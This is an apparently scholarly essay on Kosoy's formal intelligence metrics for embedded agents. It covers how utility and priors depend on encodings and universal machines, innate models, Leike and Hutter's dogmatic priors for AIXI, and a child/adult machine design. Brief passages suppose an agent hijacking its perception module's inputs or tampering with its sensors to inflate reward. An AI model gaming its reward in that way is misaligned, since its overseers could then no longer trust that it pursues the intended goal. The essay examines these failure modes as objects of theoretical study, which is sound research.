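Most decisions fall between these cases, with many worlds and some advantage on each side. Let $G$ be the sum of A's gains over B, each multiplied by its weight under $f$, taken over all the worlds where A does better. Let $L$ be the same sum for the worlds where B does better. Under $f$, A is the better policy if $G > L$. In the worst case, switching to $g$ shrinks every gain by $2^{K(T)}$ and enlarges every loss by $2^{K(T^{-1})}$. A is therefore certain to stay ahead only if

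$$\frac{G}{L} \;>\; 2^{K(T) + K(T^{-1})}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 1,024. Suppose the program for world 2 had 25 bits instead of 18. Under $f$, with the transcoder, it would have 30 bits, and A would lead by 683 to 1. This is below the threshold, and under $g$, where both worlds would have 25-bit programs, B would win by 1.5 to 1. With a 26-bit program for world 2, A would lead by 1,365 to 1 under $f$, which is above the threshold, and would also win under $g$, by 1.33 to 1.

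Statisticians face the same problem because an expert's knowledge rarely fixes a single prior, meaning an assignment of probabilities before the data arrive. Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, instead use a set of priors called a density ratio class. The statistician chooses a lower bound $l(\theta)$ and an upper bound $u(\theta)$ for the weight of each possibility $\theta$. The class contains every prior that one can get by choosing weights within these bounds and rescaling them to add up to 1. For any two possibilities $\theta$ and $\theta'$, the ratio of their weights then lies between $l(\theta)/u(\theta')$ and $u(\theta)/l(\theta')$.

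The two transcoders define such a class, with $l = 2^{-K(T)} w_f$ and $u = 2^{K(T^{-1})} w_f$. Wang and colleagues also give the lowest probability that any prior in the class assigns to an event $E$. In the discrete case, it is

$$\underline{P}(E) = \frac{\sum_{E} l}{\sum_{E} l + \sum_{\text{not } E} u}.$$

An event's probability is lowest when everything inside it gets its lowest weight and everything outside gets its highest. With 5-bit transcoders, an event with probability 0.9 under $f$ could have any probability from about 0.009 to 0.9999 under another weighting in the class.

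This is the worst case over all weightings within the bounds. A given encoding $g$ gives only one of those weightings, which may not be near the extremes. A lead below the threshold can therefore survive a change of encoding, but the bound alone doesn't guarantee this.

The threshold also clears up an ambiguity in Kosoy's statement that the choice of encoding affects expectation values only marginally. If all utilities are positive, changing the weights by a bounded factor changes the expected utility by a bounded factor. But her utility function subtracts a penalty for faulty cells, so it can be negative. Suppose that some histories contribute $+5$ and others $-4$, for a total of $+1$. If a new encoding halves the weights of the first group and leaves the others alone, the total becomes $-1.5$, so even its sign changes. A comparison of two policies always mixes gains and losses in this way,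 unless one policy is at least as good as the other everywhere.

### Three ways to write down the same gliders

When the reader who had said that most of the work lies in defining $f$ questioned the bound, Kosoy replied with three encodings of the Game of Life, all of which go through the cells in the same fixed order. The plain encoding, described earlier, writes 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one. The inverted encoding swaps the two digits. The third uses a running XOR (short for "exclusive or"), in which a cell is alive if the number of 1s in the string, up to and including that cell's digit, is odd. Five cells that are dead, alive, alive, dead and alive are written as 01101 in the plain encoding, 10010 in the inverted one and 01011 in the running XOR.

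The third string can be read as a list of changes. Its first bit gives the state of the first cell, and each later bit is 1 if its cell differs from the one before it. Changing one bit of this running-XOR string therefore flips the corresponding cell and every cell after it, whereas the same change to a plain string flips only one cell.

Kosoy argues that if the glider maximizer lives inside the Game of Life, its different actions lead to different continuations of the histories that contain it. The three encodings turn these continuations into very different strings, but an action has much the same effect on the number of gliders under each encoding.

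This is the favourable case from the two-world example, and Kosoy is right to call the dependence on encoding marginal here. A program that simulates the Game of Life and prints the result in one of the three formats needs only a short extra step to print it in another. If the running XOR takes 3 more bits than the plain encoding for all the histories that matter, every score falls by a factor of 8 and the ranking stays the same. The plain and inverted encodings may not differ in length at all, since a simulator can print live cells as 0s as easily as 1s.

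The reader objected that the result still depends on how much weight each possible Life universe receives, which depends strongly on $f$. Kosoy's three encodings don't answer this objection, because they show only that the same action produces about the same gliders in any notation. An agent that doesn't know which universe it inhabits also has to weigh universes against each other.

### Balances and transactions

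Kosoy's own encodings can give different values for those weights. The plain encoding is like a list of a bank account's daily balances, and the running XOR is like a list of its transactions. Both lists contain the same information, and neither is contrived.

As an invented example, the single-lamp universe could have either of two histories. In the first, the lamp is lit only on prime-numbered days. In the second, somebody flips the switch on those days, and the lamp stays as it is until the next flip. A short program can print the string 0110101…, with a 1 in every prime position. This string describes the first history if we read it as a plain record, with the lamp lit on days 2, 3, 5 and 7 of the first week, but the second if we read it as a running XOR, with the lamp lit on days 2, 5 and 6.

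The same short program produces a different world under each encoding. To print the other world, the program needs an extra step that adds up the changes or takes the differences between days. If either step adds 5 bits to the program's length, the first history has 32 times the second's weight under the plain encoding and 1/32 of the second's weight under the running XOR. If the stakes are equal and an agent can prepare for only one history, it will prepare for the first under the plain encoding and the second under the running XOR.

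Each encoding gives short descriptions to the worlds that are simple in its own terms. Neither the lamp itself nor a goal such as "as much light as possible" determines whether the lamp should be recorded as states or as changes. A similar mismatch can arise within a single agent if its theory of physics and its utility function use different encodings.

Realistic transcoders would be longer than five bits. In his paper, Hutter uses the standard notation for "up to a constant" and explains that he means a constant of reasonable size, such as 100 but not $2^{500}$. A transcoder of 100 bits is short, but it corresponds to a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, on the weights, and a comparison between two policies could shift by the square of that factor.

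Hutter sets the constants aside for most of the paper and lists them at the end among the approach's unsolved problems.

### An encoding that forces a silly action

Honest encodings can disagree, and a dishonest one might distort the choice of policy much more. The same reader objected that Kosoy's bound would seem to prove that even an unreasonable encoding, one that arranges the universe to contain no detectable gliders, gives nearly the right answer. Kosoy replied that $f$ has to be one-to-one, so it can neither create nor destroy information, and that some programs will produce gliders and others won't, whatever $f$ is. The reader accepted this but pointed out that $f$ could still be designed to produce gliders only in universes with some silly property. The agent would then care only about those universes, and the silly property would in effect become its utility function.

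The final version of the objection directly concerns the agent's behaviour. Let $s$ be what the agent sees, and let $a$ be a short rule that prescribes a silly action $a(s)$ for every $s$. Because the agent knows only part of its world, what it sees is nearly always consistent with infinitely many states of the world in which $a(s)$ happens to be the right action. So one can choose $f$ to assign high-weight strings to these states and low-weight strings to states that call for any other action. The agent will then follow $a$. The reader thought that such an encoding would need a description not much longer than $a$ itself, and that it would fail only if the agent had unrealistically good information.

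An invented case shows how little this takes. An agent walks along an endless row of safes, each with a visible serial number and a hidden code. It may enter one code at each safe, and every safe it opens adds to its utility, with later safes counting for less so that the total stays bounded. Consider two worlds. In one, every code consists of zeros. In the other, the code of each safe is its serial number written backwards. A plain encoding records the codes as they are. If the rule for reversing numbers takes 20 bits, the second world's program is 20 bits longer, and the policy of always entering zeros beats the policy of entering reversed serial numbers by $2^{20}$, about a million to one. (The example treats the agent's entries as an outside input, so that only the codes affect the length of a program.)

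The rigged encoding compares each code with the reversed serial number and records a 1 wherever they differ. It loses no information, because anyone who knows the rule can recover the code. The world whose codes are reversed serial numbers becomes a string of zeros, and the world whose codes are all zeros becomes a string of reversed serial numbers. The 20 extra bits therefore move from the first world to the second, and entering reversed serial numbers now wins by a million to one at every safe in the row.

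Recording the differences a second time restores the original codes, so the same 20-bit program transcodes in both directions. The ratio between the two policies has changed by a factor of $2^{40}$, which is again the most the bound allows.

### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy agreed that the weights of Life histories, including those that break Conway's law, depend on $f$, but answered that they do so exactly as strongly as the Solomonoff measure depends on the choice of universal machine. An encoding that makes the agent take a silly action must therefore be about as complex as a universal machine that makes it take the same action.

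One half of this equivalence is easy to check. Given an ordinary universal machine and a rigged encoding, we can build a new machine that runs the old one and translates its output from the rigged encoding into the plain one. The new machine is still universal, and it is more complex than the old one only by the length of the translation program. Used with the plain encoding, it gives every history the weight that the old machine gave it under the rigged encoding. Rigging the machine can therefore achieve anything that rigging the encoding can, with about the same added complexity.

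The other half needs an argument that Kosoy did not give. An encoding can only redistribute the existing weights among the histories, but a new machine can also change the weights, so some rigged machines may have no counterpart among encodings. This gap doesn't weaken her case, because it would make encodings less dangerous than new machines.

Her reply establishes that the encoding adds no new kind of arbitrariness, so anyone who already accepts an arbitrary choice of universal machine has no special reason to object to an arbitrary choice of encoding. But it doesn't establish that either choice is harmless. Kosoy said that such differences become negligible for agents with large amounts of evidence, though the reader doubted that evidence could correct a factor that acts on utilities as it can correct a prediction.

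The larger a policy's lead, the more complex an encoding must be to overturn it. Since the two transcoders have nearly the same length, overturning a lead of $2^k$ to 1 takes a transcoder of at least about $k/2$ bits. For a lead of $2^{1000}$ to 1, that is 500 bits of well-chosen code, which nobody would write by accident. For a lead of a million to one, it is only 10 bits, and the constants that the theory ignores could easily be larger than that.

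A designer could always use the simplest available encoding. This rule would exclude the encoding for the safes, which is the plain one with an extra step, and would exclude longer riggings even more firmly. But simplicity is measured relative to a universal machine, and a rigged machine could make the rigged encoding the simplest. The rule also gives poor guidance on balances and transactions, where the two encodings are about equally simple and the choice may depend on a difference of a bit or two on whichever machine the designer happens to use. Yet that choice would reverse the ranking of the lamp's two histories, with a factor of 1,024 between the two verdicts.

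## Must the agent's model of itself supply the ontology of its values?

The choice of encoding matters because the utility function has to cover every string of bits. In her first proposals, Kosoy avoided this problem by giving the agent a model of a world that contained its own hardware and defining utility in terms of that model. Nobody had to decide what would count as a clean room in a completely different kind of universe. She abandoned this approach in March 2014, largely because of what would happen to an agent whose model was wrong.

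### One model for two jobs

The model was originally meant to fix another defect of Legg and Hutter's measure, which Kosoy calls the duality problem or anvil problem. Because their agent is separate from its environment, it could drop an anvil on the computer that runs it and expect its observations to continue. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had already proposed a framework at the other extreme, in which the environment computes the agent and can alter or destroy it. In one of their examples, the agent is a patch of cells in the Game of Life, and its utility is 1 as long as a pattern called its "heart" survives. If gliders can destroy the heart, the agent has to learn to avoid them.

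Kosoy found this framework too general because it puts no constraints on the environment, and nobody can sensibly program a machine without some idea of how it works. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* (2013) therefore added a tentative model of the universe, which *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (2014) renamed the innate model, $N$. A universe is now a sequence of whole numbers $Y = (y_0, y_1, y_2, \dots)$, each encoding the universe's complete state at one step. In its simplest form, $N$ contains only the rules of a Turing machine with some sensory registers, whose contents may change in any way. A richer $N$ also describes the machine's surroundings.

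Kosoy also expected a rich model to solve the ontology problem, because utility could depend on anything the model included. If $N$ describes rooms and dust, the cleaning robot can value clean rooms directly, so taping a photograph over its lens doesn't increase its utility. The model thus described how the agent's hardware worked and supplied the terms for defining its values. In 2013 Kosoy advised making the model as complex as possible.

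### How far to trust the model

If the agent were certain of $N$, it could never learn that $N$ was wrong. If it had no confidence in $N$ at all, its programmer would have nothing to work with. Kosoy's compromise gives each hypothesis $H$ about the sequence $Y$ the weight

$$w(H) = 2^{-L(H)}\left(1 - e^{-t(H)/t}\right).$$

$H$ is a program that computes each state from the earlier ones, and $L(H)$ is its length in bits, so the first factor favours short programs in the usual way. The number of steps for which $H$ agrees with $N$ is $t(H)$, and the constant $t$ sets how long the agent expects $N$ to hold. The second factor is 1 if $H$ never departs from $N$, and roughly $t(H)/t$ if it departs early. (The weights still need rescaling to add up to 1.)

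Suppose $t$ is 1,000 steps. A 30-bit hypothesis that always agrees with $N$ has a weight of $2^{-30}$. A 20-bit hypothesis that departs from $N$ after 10 steps gains a factor of about 1,000 from its shorter program but loses a factor of about 100, so its weight is about 10 times that of the 30-bit hypothesis. If $t$ is 100,000 steps, it loses a factor of about 10,000, and its weight is only about a tenth of the 30-bit hypothesis's.

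A commenter on the 2014 post thought that very simple hypotheses could be a problem. Let $N$ describe a Turing machine, with each state written as one large number, and let $H$ be the hypothesis that the numbers count upwards (1, 2, 3, 4). If both start from the same number, $H$ agrees with $N$ for one step and is much simpler. The commenter asked how the agent would ever show that $H$ is wrong. Kosoy answered that a sufficiently large $t$ suppresses even the simplest hypotheses of this kind.

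$t$ might have to be very large. If counting takes 100 fewer bits than the best hypothesis that respects $N$, then $t$ must exceed $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$ steps. A hypothesis in which the hardware breaks after a billion steps then has a penalty of about 70 bits. Such an agent might expect to survive a falling anvil if adding an exception for its own hardware to the laws of physics takes fewer than 70 bits.

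The commenter also doubted that an agent with a classical $N$ could ever discover quantum mechanics. A quantum state isn't a list of particle positions, so a quantum hypothesis would seem to disagree with $N$ at once. Kosoy replied that $Y$ is the projection of the universe onto the terms of $N$, not the universe itself. A hypothesis can combine quantum mechanics with decoherence theory, which explains why large objects look classical, and output the resulting classical history. It will then agree with $N$ for a long time, and $L(H)$ covers both the physics and the translation.

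### What happens when the model is wrong

Within weeks, Kosoy herself had listed several faults of this metric. One was that the constant $t$ is hard to set. She had conjectured that below a critical value $t^*$, the agent trusts its own mind too little to deduce anything, and that above it, the agent can use what it already knows to learn more. She expected intelligence scores to change abruptly at $t^*$, as in a phase transition, but she had no method for finding $t^*$.

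The weights also conflict with updateless decision theory because they build in an update. They resemble what an agent would get by starting from the Solomonoff measure and then observing $N$ hold for a while. Kosoy called the result "partially updated" and suggested keeping $t$ at $t^*$ to limit this conflict.

Another fault appears when the agent is absent from one of the possible worlds. In a variant of counterfactual mugging, the earlier case of the predictor that tosses a coin, nobody ever builds the agent if the coin lands tails. The predictor then gives $10,000 to a hospital if it predicts that the agent would have paid $100 on heads. An updateless agent that cares enough about the hospital should pay on heads. But under $N$, the agent's machine exists. A history without the machine is inconsistent with $N$ from the start, so $t(H)$ and the history's weight are both zero. The agent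 therefore keeps its $100, however much it cares about the hospital.

The same fault affects acausal trade, in which agents that can never interact cooperate by predicting one another. Kosoy saw two possible exceptions. Someone might construct an $N$ that leaves the agent's existence open. Or $N$ might describe the universe by a quantum wave function, and the utility function would then also cover other branches, including those without the agent.

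If $N$ has no state for a destroyed machine, an agent that learns its machine can be destroyed has no way to value what happens afterwards. Kosoy suggested that such an agent might conclude its machine leaves behind a "ghost" that behaves at random. She called this the weak anvil problem and recommended choosing an $N$ that allows for the machine's destruction.

Kosoy's last complaint was that a small error in $N$ can destroy the agent's trust in its own mind. Suppose the agent discovers that something violated $N$ at step 3. Every remaining hypothesis then has $t(H) = 3$, so the second factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. A hypothesis on which the machine works perfectly from step 4 onwards gets no more weight than an equally short one on which its memory is scrambled. Kosoy compared the agent to a Boltzmann brain, which has no grounds for trusting its own memories.

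The more detail $N$ contains, the more ways it can be wrong. In Kosoy's example, $N$ describes the agent as a human brain at the level of quantum field theory, but the agent discovers that it is a computer simulation that models nothing smaller than molecules. Its thinking may be much the same as before. But $N$ has been wrong almost from the beginning, so the agent loses its grounds for trusting any of its reasoning, including the reasoning that led to the discovery.

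Kosoy's reply about quantum mechanics doesn't help here, because although a fine-grained universe has a projection onto a coarse model, a coarse universe lacks the details that a fine-grained model requires. The two jobs of $N$ therefore conflict. $N$ should assume as little as possible so that the agent can safely trust its own mind, but it needs a rich vocabulary to express what the agent cares about.

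### An ideal machine and a physical universe

In March 2014 Kosoy gave the two jobs to two different universes. The first, $X$, is an ideal universe in which the agent's hardware works exactly as $N$ prescribes, and no anvil can break it. The second, $Y$, is the physical universe. It can be any sequence at all, with or without the agent, and the utility function looks only at $Y$. The score of a program $q$ is

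$$I_U(q) = \mathbb{E}_X\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_Y\big[\,\mathbb{E}_L[\,U(Y) \mid Q(X) = q\,]\,\big]\;\Big|\; N\,\Big].$$

The function $Q$ extracts the agent's program from $X$, for example from the machine's memory at step 0. The innermost expectation, $\mathbb{E}_L$, estimates the utility of $Y$ assuming this program is $q$. The next expectation averages over physical universes using the plain Solomonoff measure. The outermost expectation averages over ideal universes, also using the Solomonoff measure, but excludes those that violate $N$.

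$X$ and $Y$ are the outputs of two random programs, and no signal passes between them. Their only connection is the supposition inside $\mathbb{E}_L$, which is purely logical. Two people who separately multiply 4,817 by 3,926 get the same answer because the answer is a fact of arithmetic. Similarly, suppose that $X$ contains a simplified engineer who programs the ideal machine, and $Y$ contains a real engineer who programs a real chip that sometimes overheats. If the simplified engineer is a good approximate model of the real one, then supposing that the ideal machine receives $q$ is a reason to think that the chip receives $q$ too.

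Ordinary conditional probability would give bad scores. In 2013 Kosoy imagined pink unicorns that produce a lot of utility and have a fetish for one program. The existence of that program would be evidence of unicorns, so it would score highly even if it achieved very little itself. With logical conditioning, the universe's generating program stays fixed, and the score depends only on what follows from supposing that the agent runs $q$.

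Kosoy's February metric already used this kind of conditioning, with a simple model of logical uncertainty. The model assigns truth values to all mathematical statements by coin flips and discards every assignment that contains a contradiction of up to a chosen length. Consider an agent whose utility is 0.3 if it outputs 0 and 0.8 if it outputs 1. A short proof leads from each output to its utility, but only a long proof shows which output the agent will produce. At an intermediate length, both outputs are still possible and each has about the right value. At a greater length, a proof rules out one output, so conditioning on it no longer makes sense.

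For the March metric, she weighed proofs instead. For each binary digit of $U(Y)$, she compared the proofs that $Q(X) = q$ implies the digit is 1 with the proofs that it implies the digit is 0, giving shorter proofs more weight. If the proofs for 1 have three times the total weight of the proofs for 0, the expected digit is 3/4.

A commenter on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), a LessWrong post about how an agent connects its experiences to its hardware, explained how an updateless agent could locate itself through such proofs. The agent knows its own program but has no concept of a transistor. To prove that the world behaves in a certain way if the program does, it has to find events in the world that correspond to the program's inputs and outputs. It would find its transistors this way, and perhaps several copies of itself, without anyone having to mark its place in $Y$ beforehand.

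This removes most of the faults Kosoy lists. There is no $t$ to set, and the weighting of physical universes involves no updating. The hospital counts even in universes where nobody builds the agent. If something in $Y$ violates $N$, that no longer undermines the agent's reasoning, because $N$ constrains only $X$. In that case the simulated brain is an imperfect copy of the ideal one, and a program scores well if its imperfect copies do a lot of good.

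The weak point is the logical link between the ideal machine's program and the programs of real machines. Kosoy argued informally that they would be correlated but didn't prove it, and she said that an agent's trust in its own proofs would require a better model of logical uncertainty. The metric also received little scrutiny at the time. One reader whose work she had drawn on admitted putting off the post for several days because it seemed so difficult.

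### The price of the repair

The agent's values no longer depend on its model of itself. The cleaning robot's $N$ can be limited to the rules of its processor, while its utility function covers rooms it will never see. But $Y$ can now be any sequence, so the utility function must assign a value to every sequence. In the February version, a designer could define a clean room in the vocabulary of $N$, but now has to define it for universes that may have no rooms, dust or space. Kosoy acknowledged that the ontology problem had come back in a different form, and sketched the extension of the glider count that she later developed in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*.

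The commenter on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* had identified the same difficulty. An updateless agent needs a utility function that applies at the base level of reality, but people know paperclips only through perception, and nobody knows how the base level represents them. Someone suggested giving the agent a perception module that counts paperclips and heavily penalizing any tampering with it. The commenter objected that an updateless utility function is a closed mathematical expression with no variable that refers to perception. Even with a theory of how perceptions arise, the agent might hijack the module's inputs instead of making paperclips.

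Kosoy said on 2 March 2014, in reply to a question, that her metric allowed one to define an updateless agent that values its perceptions. This was true of the February version because the sensory registers were part of $N$ and utility could depend on them. Six days later she published the replacement, which puts those registers in $X$, and its utility function does not depend on $X$.

### Reading the goal from storage

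So far, each score applies to a program paired with one utility function. Kosoy also wanted a measure of intelligence in general, because some utility functions are too easy to satisfy. For instance, if a utility function assigns 1 to every history, every program satisfies it perfectly.

In February her solution was to attach a storage device to the agent's machine. $N$ does not specify the device's contents, and the utility function is whatever formula the device holds at step 0. This is safer than a reward signal, because the agent can't raise its score by overwriting the device at step 1.

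In the March version, the storage device is part of the ideal universe. At step 0 it holds a program $u$ that computes some utility function, and $N$ imposes no other condition on its initial contents. The score formula is unchanged, except that $u$, read from $X$, replaces the fixed $U$ and takes $Y$ as its input. A program now scores well if it can read whatever goal is in storage and pursue it effectively in the physical universe.

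An agent of this kind isn't quite updateless. Before it reads $u$, it is a program that many machines across the multiverse share. Some of those machines store a goal about gliders, and others store a goal about clean rooms. Kosoy called this program a "proto-agent" because it doesn't know which of the other copies to treat as itself until it reads $u$. She thought the same formalism could describe agents that don't know their own utility function, and hoped to apply it to metaethics.

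## Does the choice of universal machine matter in the same way?

Kosoy defended her encoding by comparing it to the choice of universal machine, which is just as arbitrary and which anyone using the Solomonoff measure has to make. The comparison is reassuring only if a poorly chosen machine does little harm. That is true for a system that only makes predictions, but a poor choice can ruin a system that acts.

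### The invariance theorem

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the machine because a task that takes one line in one programming language may take a page in another. The invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ of the standard kind, there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c.$$

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the usual proof. Let $U$ run a simulator of $V$ on $V$'s shortest program for $x$. $U$ then prints $x$, and the combined program is longer than $V$'s only by the length of the simulator, which is the same for every $x$. The same argument works with $U$ and $V$ swapped, so the lengths of a string's shortest LISP and Python programs differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string.

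The phrase "of the standard kind" excludes universal machines that need far longer programs than necessary. One example in the notes reads its programs in unary, so program number 1,000,000 is written as a million 1s. A 20-bit program then takes up to about a million bits and a 21-bit program up to about two million, so no constant bounds the increase in length.

The theorem means that changing the machine multiplies each weight by a bounded factor. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that, for priors that add up to 1, if complexities differ by at most $c$ bits, the weights differ by a factor of at most $4^c$.

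The theorem does not require $c$ to be small. Müller gives an extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. If the string $s$ records a million coin tosses, its weight on an ordinary machine, $U_{\text{nice}}$, is almost certainly about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Another machine, $U_{\text{bad}}$, prints $s$ if the first bit of its input is 0, and otherwise runs $U_{\text{nice}}$ on the rest of the input. $U_{\text{bad}}$ is still universal, and every ordinary program is only one bit longer on it, but the weight of $s$ is now over 1/2.

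### Why a predictor recovers

Suppose a predictor reads a computable string bit by bit and always guesses whichever next bit has more weight. Each wrong guess rules out at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at 1 or less, so after $n$ mistakes at most $2^{-n}$ is left. But the string's shortest program always outputs the correct bits, so its weight of $2^{-K}$ is never ruled out. So $n$ cannot exceed $K$, the complexity of the string.

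If a string has a 30-bit program on one machine and a 130-bit program on another, switching from the first to the second raises the maximum number of mistakes from 30 to 130. This hardly matters over a million bits, but it makes the bound uninformative over the first hundred, where a predictor can't make more than 100 mistakes anyway. Leike and Hutter (2015) acknowledge this weakness in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. With enough data, though, a predictor recovers from any choice of universal machine, even $U_{\text{bad}}$.

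### A prior that keeps an agent on a fixed policy

A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. If an action looks bad under its prior, the agent may never try it, and so never collect the evidence that would correct the prior. Leike and Hutter use this difference to show that AIXI, the ideal agent that maximises expected reward under a universal prior, has no invariance theorem. Their main construction works for any computable policy $\pi$, including "do nothing". Rewards and policy values both lie between 0 and 1.

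1. Start with an ordinary universal prior $\xi$ over environments.
2. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward drops to 0 and stays there forever. Leike and Hutter call this hell.
3. Pick a small number $\varepsilon$ and mix the two: $\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$. The mixture is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps a positive weight.
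4. Let the agent follow $\pi$ for a while. Since $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same observations along this path, nothing the agent sees can shift weight between them. After rescaling, $\nu$ has a weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\xi$ has $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, however long the agent has been watching.
5. Compare the options. Continuing with $\pi$ is worth the same under $\nu$ as under $\xi$. Departing from $\pi$ is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so it is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ in total, which is less than $\varepsilon$.

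The agent therefore follows $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to be worth more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it will stay with a policy worth 0.05 even if another policy's true value is 0.9, because it expects any departure to be worth less than 0.01. Leike and Hutter call $\xi'$ a dogmatic prior. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, this prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets every third bit right, while random guessing would get half of them right.

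One way to exclude some of these priors is to accept only machines that an ordinary machine can simulate with a short program, and that can simulate the ordinary machine with a short program in return. This rule would exclude $U_{\text{bad}}$, whose simulator has to contain the million bits of $s$, but not a dogmatic machine built for a simple policy $\pi$. By Leike and Hutter's estimates, simulating the dogmatic machine takes little more than descriptions of the ordinary machine, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, and simulating the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes about $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ bits, or 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The rule also needs an ordinary machine to start from.

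Another of their constructions is easier to reject. For an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps, they build a machine on which all policies are equally good. Each program begins with $m$ extra bits, and the machine flips the agent's $k$-th action (a 0 or a 1) whenever the $k$-th of these bits is 1. All patterns of flips have the same weight, so the environment in effect receives random actions whatever the agent does. But even the shortest program on this machine is longer than $m$ bits, and the construction fails once the agent's lifetime exceeds $m$.

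These results also undermine Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses an ordinary machine, and an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum when the machine is suitably chosen. Researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites bad priors as a reason it doesn't.

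More exploration helps only up to a point. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores more than is optimal under its prior, and its performance, averaged over time, converges to the best possible on any universal machine. But to achieve this, it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The standard is also weak, because an agent can meet it by entering a trap it can never escape, where the best it can do is still bad.

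### Snarks, and a machine with a childhood

In the post that followed her March 2014 metric, Kosoy described a version of the problem that AIXI doesn't have. AIXI stands outside its environment, so nothing can inspect its program, but a physical agent's program sits in memory that others can read. She imagined a prior that gives very high probability to a universe inhabited by Snarks. Snarks produce an enormous amount of utility when they see a robot whose machine code is 000000…, but they eat a robot with any other code and produce an enormous amount of negative utility. Under this prior, 000000… is the most intelligent program, although it does nothing. Some universal machine yields this prior, because the choice of machine can give any finite set of computable universes any positive weights that sum to less than 1.

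Kosoy's metric contains two Solomonoff measures, one over ideal universes in which the agent's hardware cannot fail and one over physical universes. She thought the physical measure could be treated as part of the utility function, with a description of its universal machine stored next to the goal, so it did not worry her. She saw the ideal measure as the problem because it determines which parts of the physical multiverse the agent appears in. An agent with limited computing power might also be so well adapted to the universe its prior favours that it could not model any other.

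Her solution divides the hardware into a child machine and an adult machine. The child receives the same inputs as the adult and sees the adult's outputs, but it has no outputs of its own and can only write to a "template memory". The human operator chooses when childhood ends, and at that moment the contents of this memory become the adult's program. Until then, the adult can run a demonstration program that tries out the adult's outputs, so that the child has something to learn from.

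The new metric scores a program $q$ for the child as if the template memory ended up containing what $q$ would have written, given the inputs the child received. It does not treat the child as actually running $q$, so Snarks that inspect the child's code do not affect the score. Snarks can still inspect the adult's program, but the child writes that program after observing the world.

A reader asked to see the calculation for something simple, such as a thermostat. Kosoy replied that it would be very complicated, partly because no program can compute Solomonoff probabilities. She added that a simpler, computable set of universes could perhaps illustrate the idea. She also expected a similar bias in the agent's prior over mathematical statements, and proposed an even earlier stage, the "fetus", which would learn mathematics before receiving any input.

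She wrote that it would be very valuable to formulate and prove a theorem saying in what sense the new metric depends only weakly on the universal machine. No one appears to have done so, and Leike and Hutter's construction suggests that such a theorem could not hold for all universal machines. Suppose that the Snarks hide until the end of childhood and then punish every adult program except 000000…. The child's observations fit this hypothesis as well as they fit the same world without Snarks, so they cannot change the relative weights of the two. Childhood can correct only biases that lead to wrong predictions before it ends.

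### Can evidence correct the choice?

Kosoy expected that enough evidence would make the differences between machines negligible. Her critic pointed out that a factor of $2^K$ is acceptable in prediction because it causes at most $K$ errors, but doubted that evidence could correct a factor that acts on utilities.

Kosoy is right when the machine distorts a belief about facts. Suppose a machine favours world A over world B by $2^{100}$ to 1, and that B predicts each new observation with certainty while A gives it a probability of 1/2. After 100 observations the odds are even, and after 120 they favour B by about a million to one.

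But the critic is right about the weights in her construction, because they determine how much the agent cares about things as well as what it believes. The agent may know everything about the two laptops that run the Game of Life, including where they are and what is in their memories, and still count gliders on the first as far more important because the second takes a slightly longer program to find and read. If the universal machine made the second laptop easier to describe, the agent would have the opposite preference. No observation can settle which machine is right, because the agent isn't uncertain about anything.

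The problem is more serious for an updateless agent because it never revises its weights. It can still respond to evidence, since its policy can prescribe different actions for different observations. Its action on seeing a red light usually matters only in worlds where the light is red, so the other worlds don't affect which action is best, and the agent acts just as if it had updated. Kosoy's answer still works in such cases.

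The choice of universal machine doesn't matter in the same way in Dai's case of the predictor and the coin. Two worlds with separate programs, one for heads and one for tails, can replace the coin. If both programs are equally long, an updateless agent should still pay the $100. On another machine, the program for the tails world might be 7 bits longer, which would divide that world's weight by 128. The possible gain of $10,000 would then count for only about $78 against the loss of $100, so the agent should refuse. Even a million years of watching the heads world wouldn't change this result, because the agent keeps the weight it gave the tails world at the start. An agent that updates would refuse on either machine.

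### Looking for a natural machine

If we can't use evidence to choose between the machines, we may be able to use mathematics. $U_{\text{bad}}$ looks contrived, and Müller tried to define this impression precisely. He noticed that $U_{\text{bad}}$ can imitate $U_{\text{nice}}$ after reading a single 1, while $U_{\text{nice}}$ needs about a million bits to imitate $U_{\text{bad}}$. Perhaps unnatural machines are those that are hard for other machines to imitate.

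To test this idea, he let the machines imitate one another at random. After reading its first bits, a machine treats the rest of its input as some other machine would. One can therefore feed it coin flips and follow it from one universal machine to the next. If the share of time spent at each machine settled down, these shares would be natural weights $\mu$, with

$$\mu(U) = \sum_V \mu(V)\, P_V(U),$$

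where $P_V(U)$ is the probability that $V$ turns into $U$. Averaging over all machines with these weights would give a Solomonoff measure that depended on no particular machine.

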